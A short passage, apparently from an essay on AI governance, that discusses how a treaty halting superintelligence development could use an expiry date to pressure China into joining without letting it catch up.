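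A coalition that started without China could put an expiry date in the treaty, so that the halt would end unless China joined by then. If Chinese leaders feared an American superintelligence, they would have a reason to join before the United States resumed development. But if they cared more about catching up, they could use the years before the deadline to do so and then let the halt lapse. The coalition would therefore have to set the date early enough that China would still be behind.
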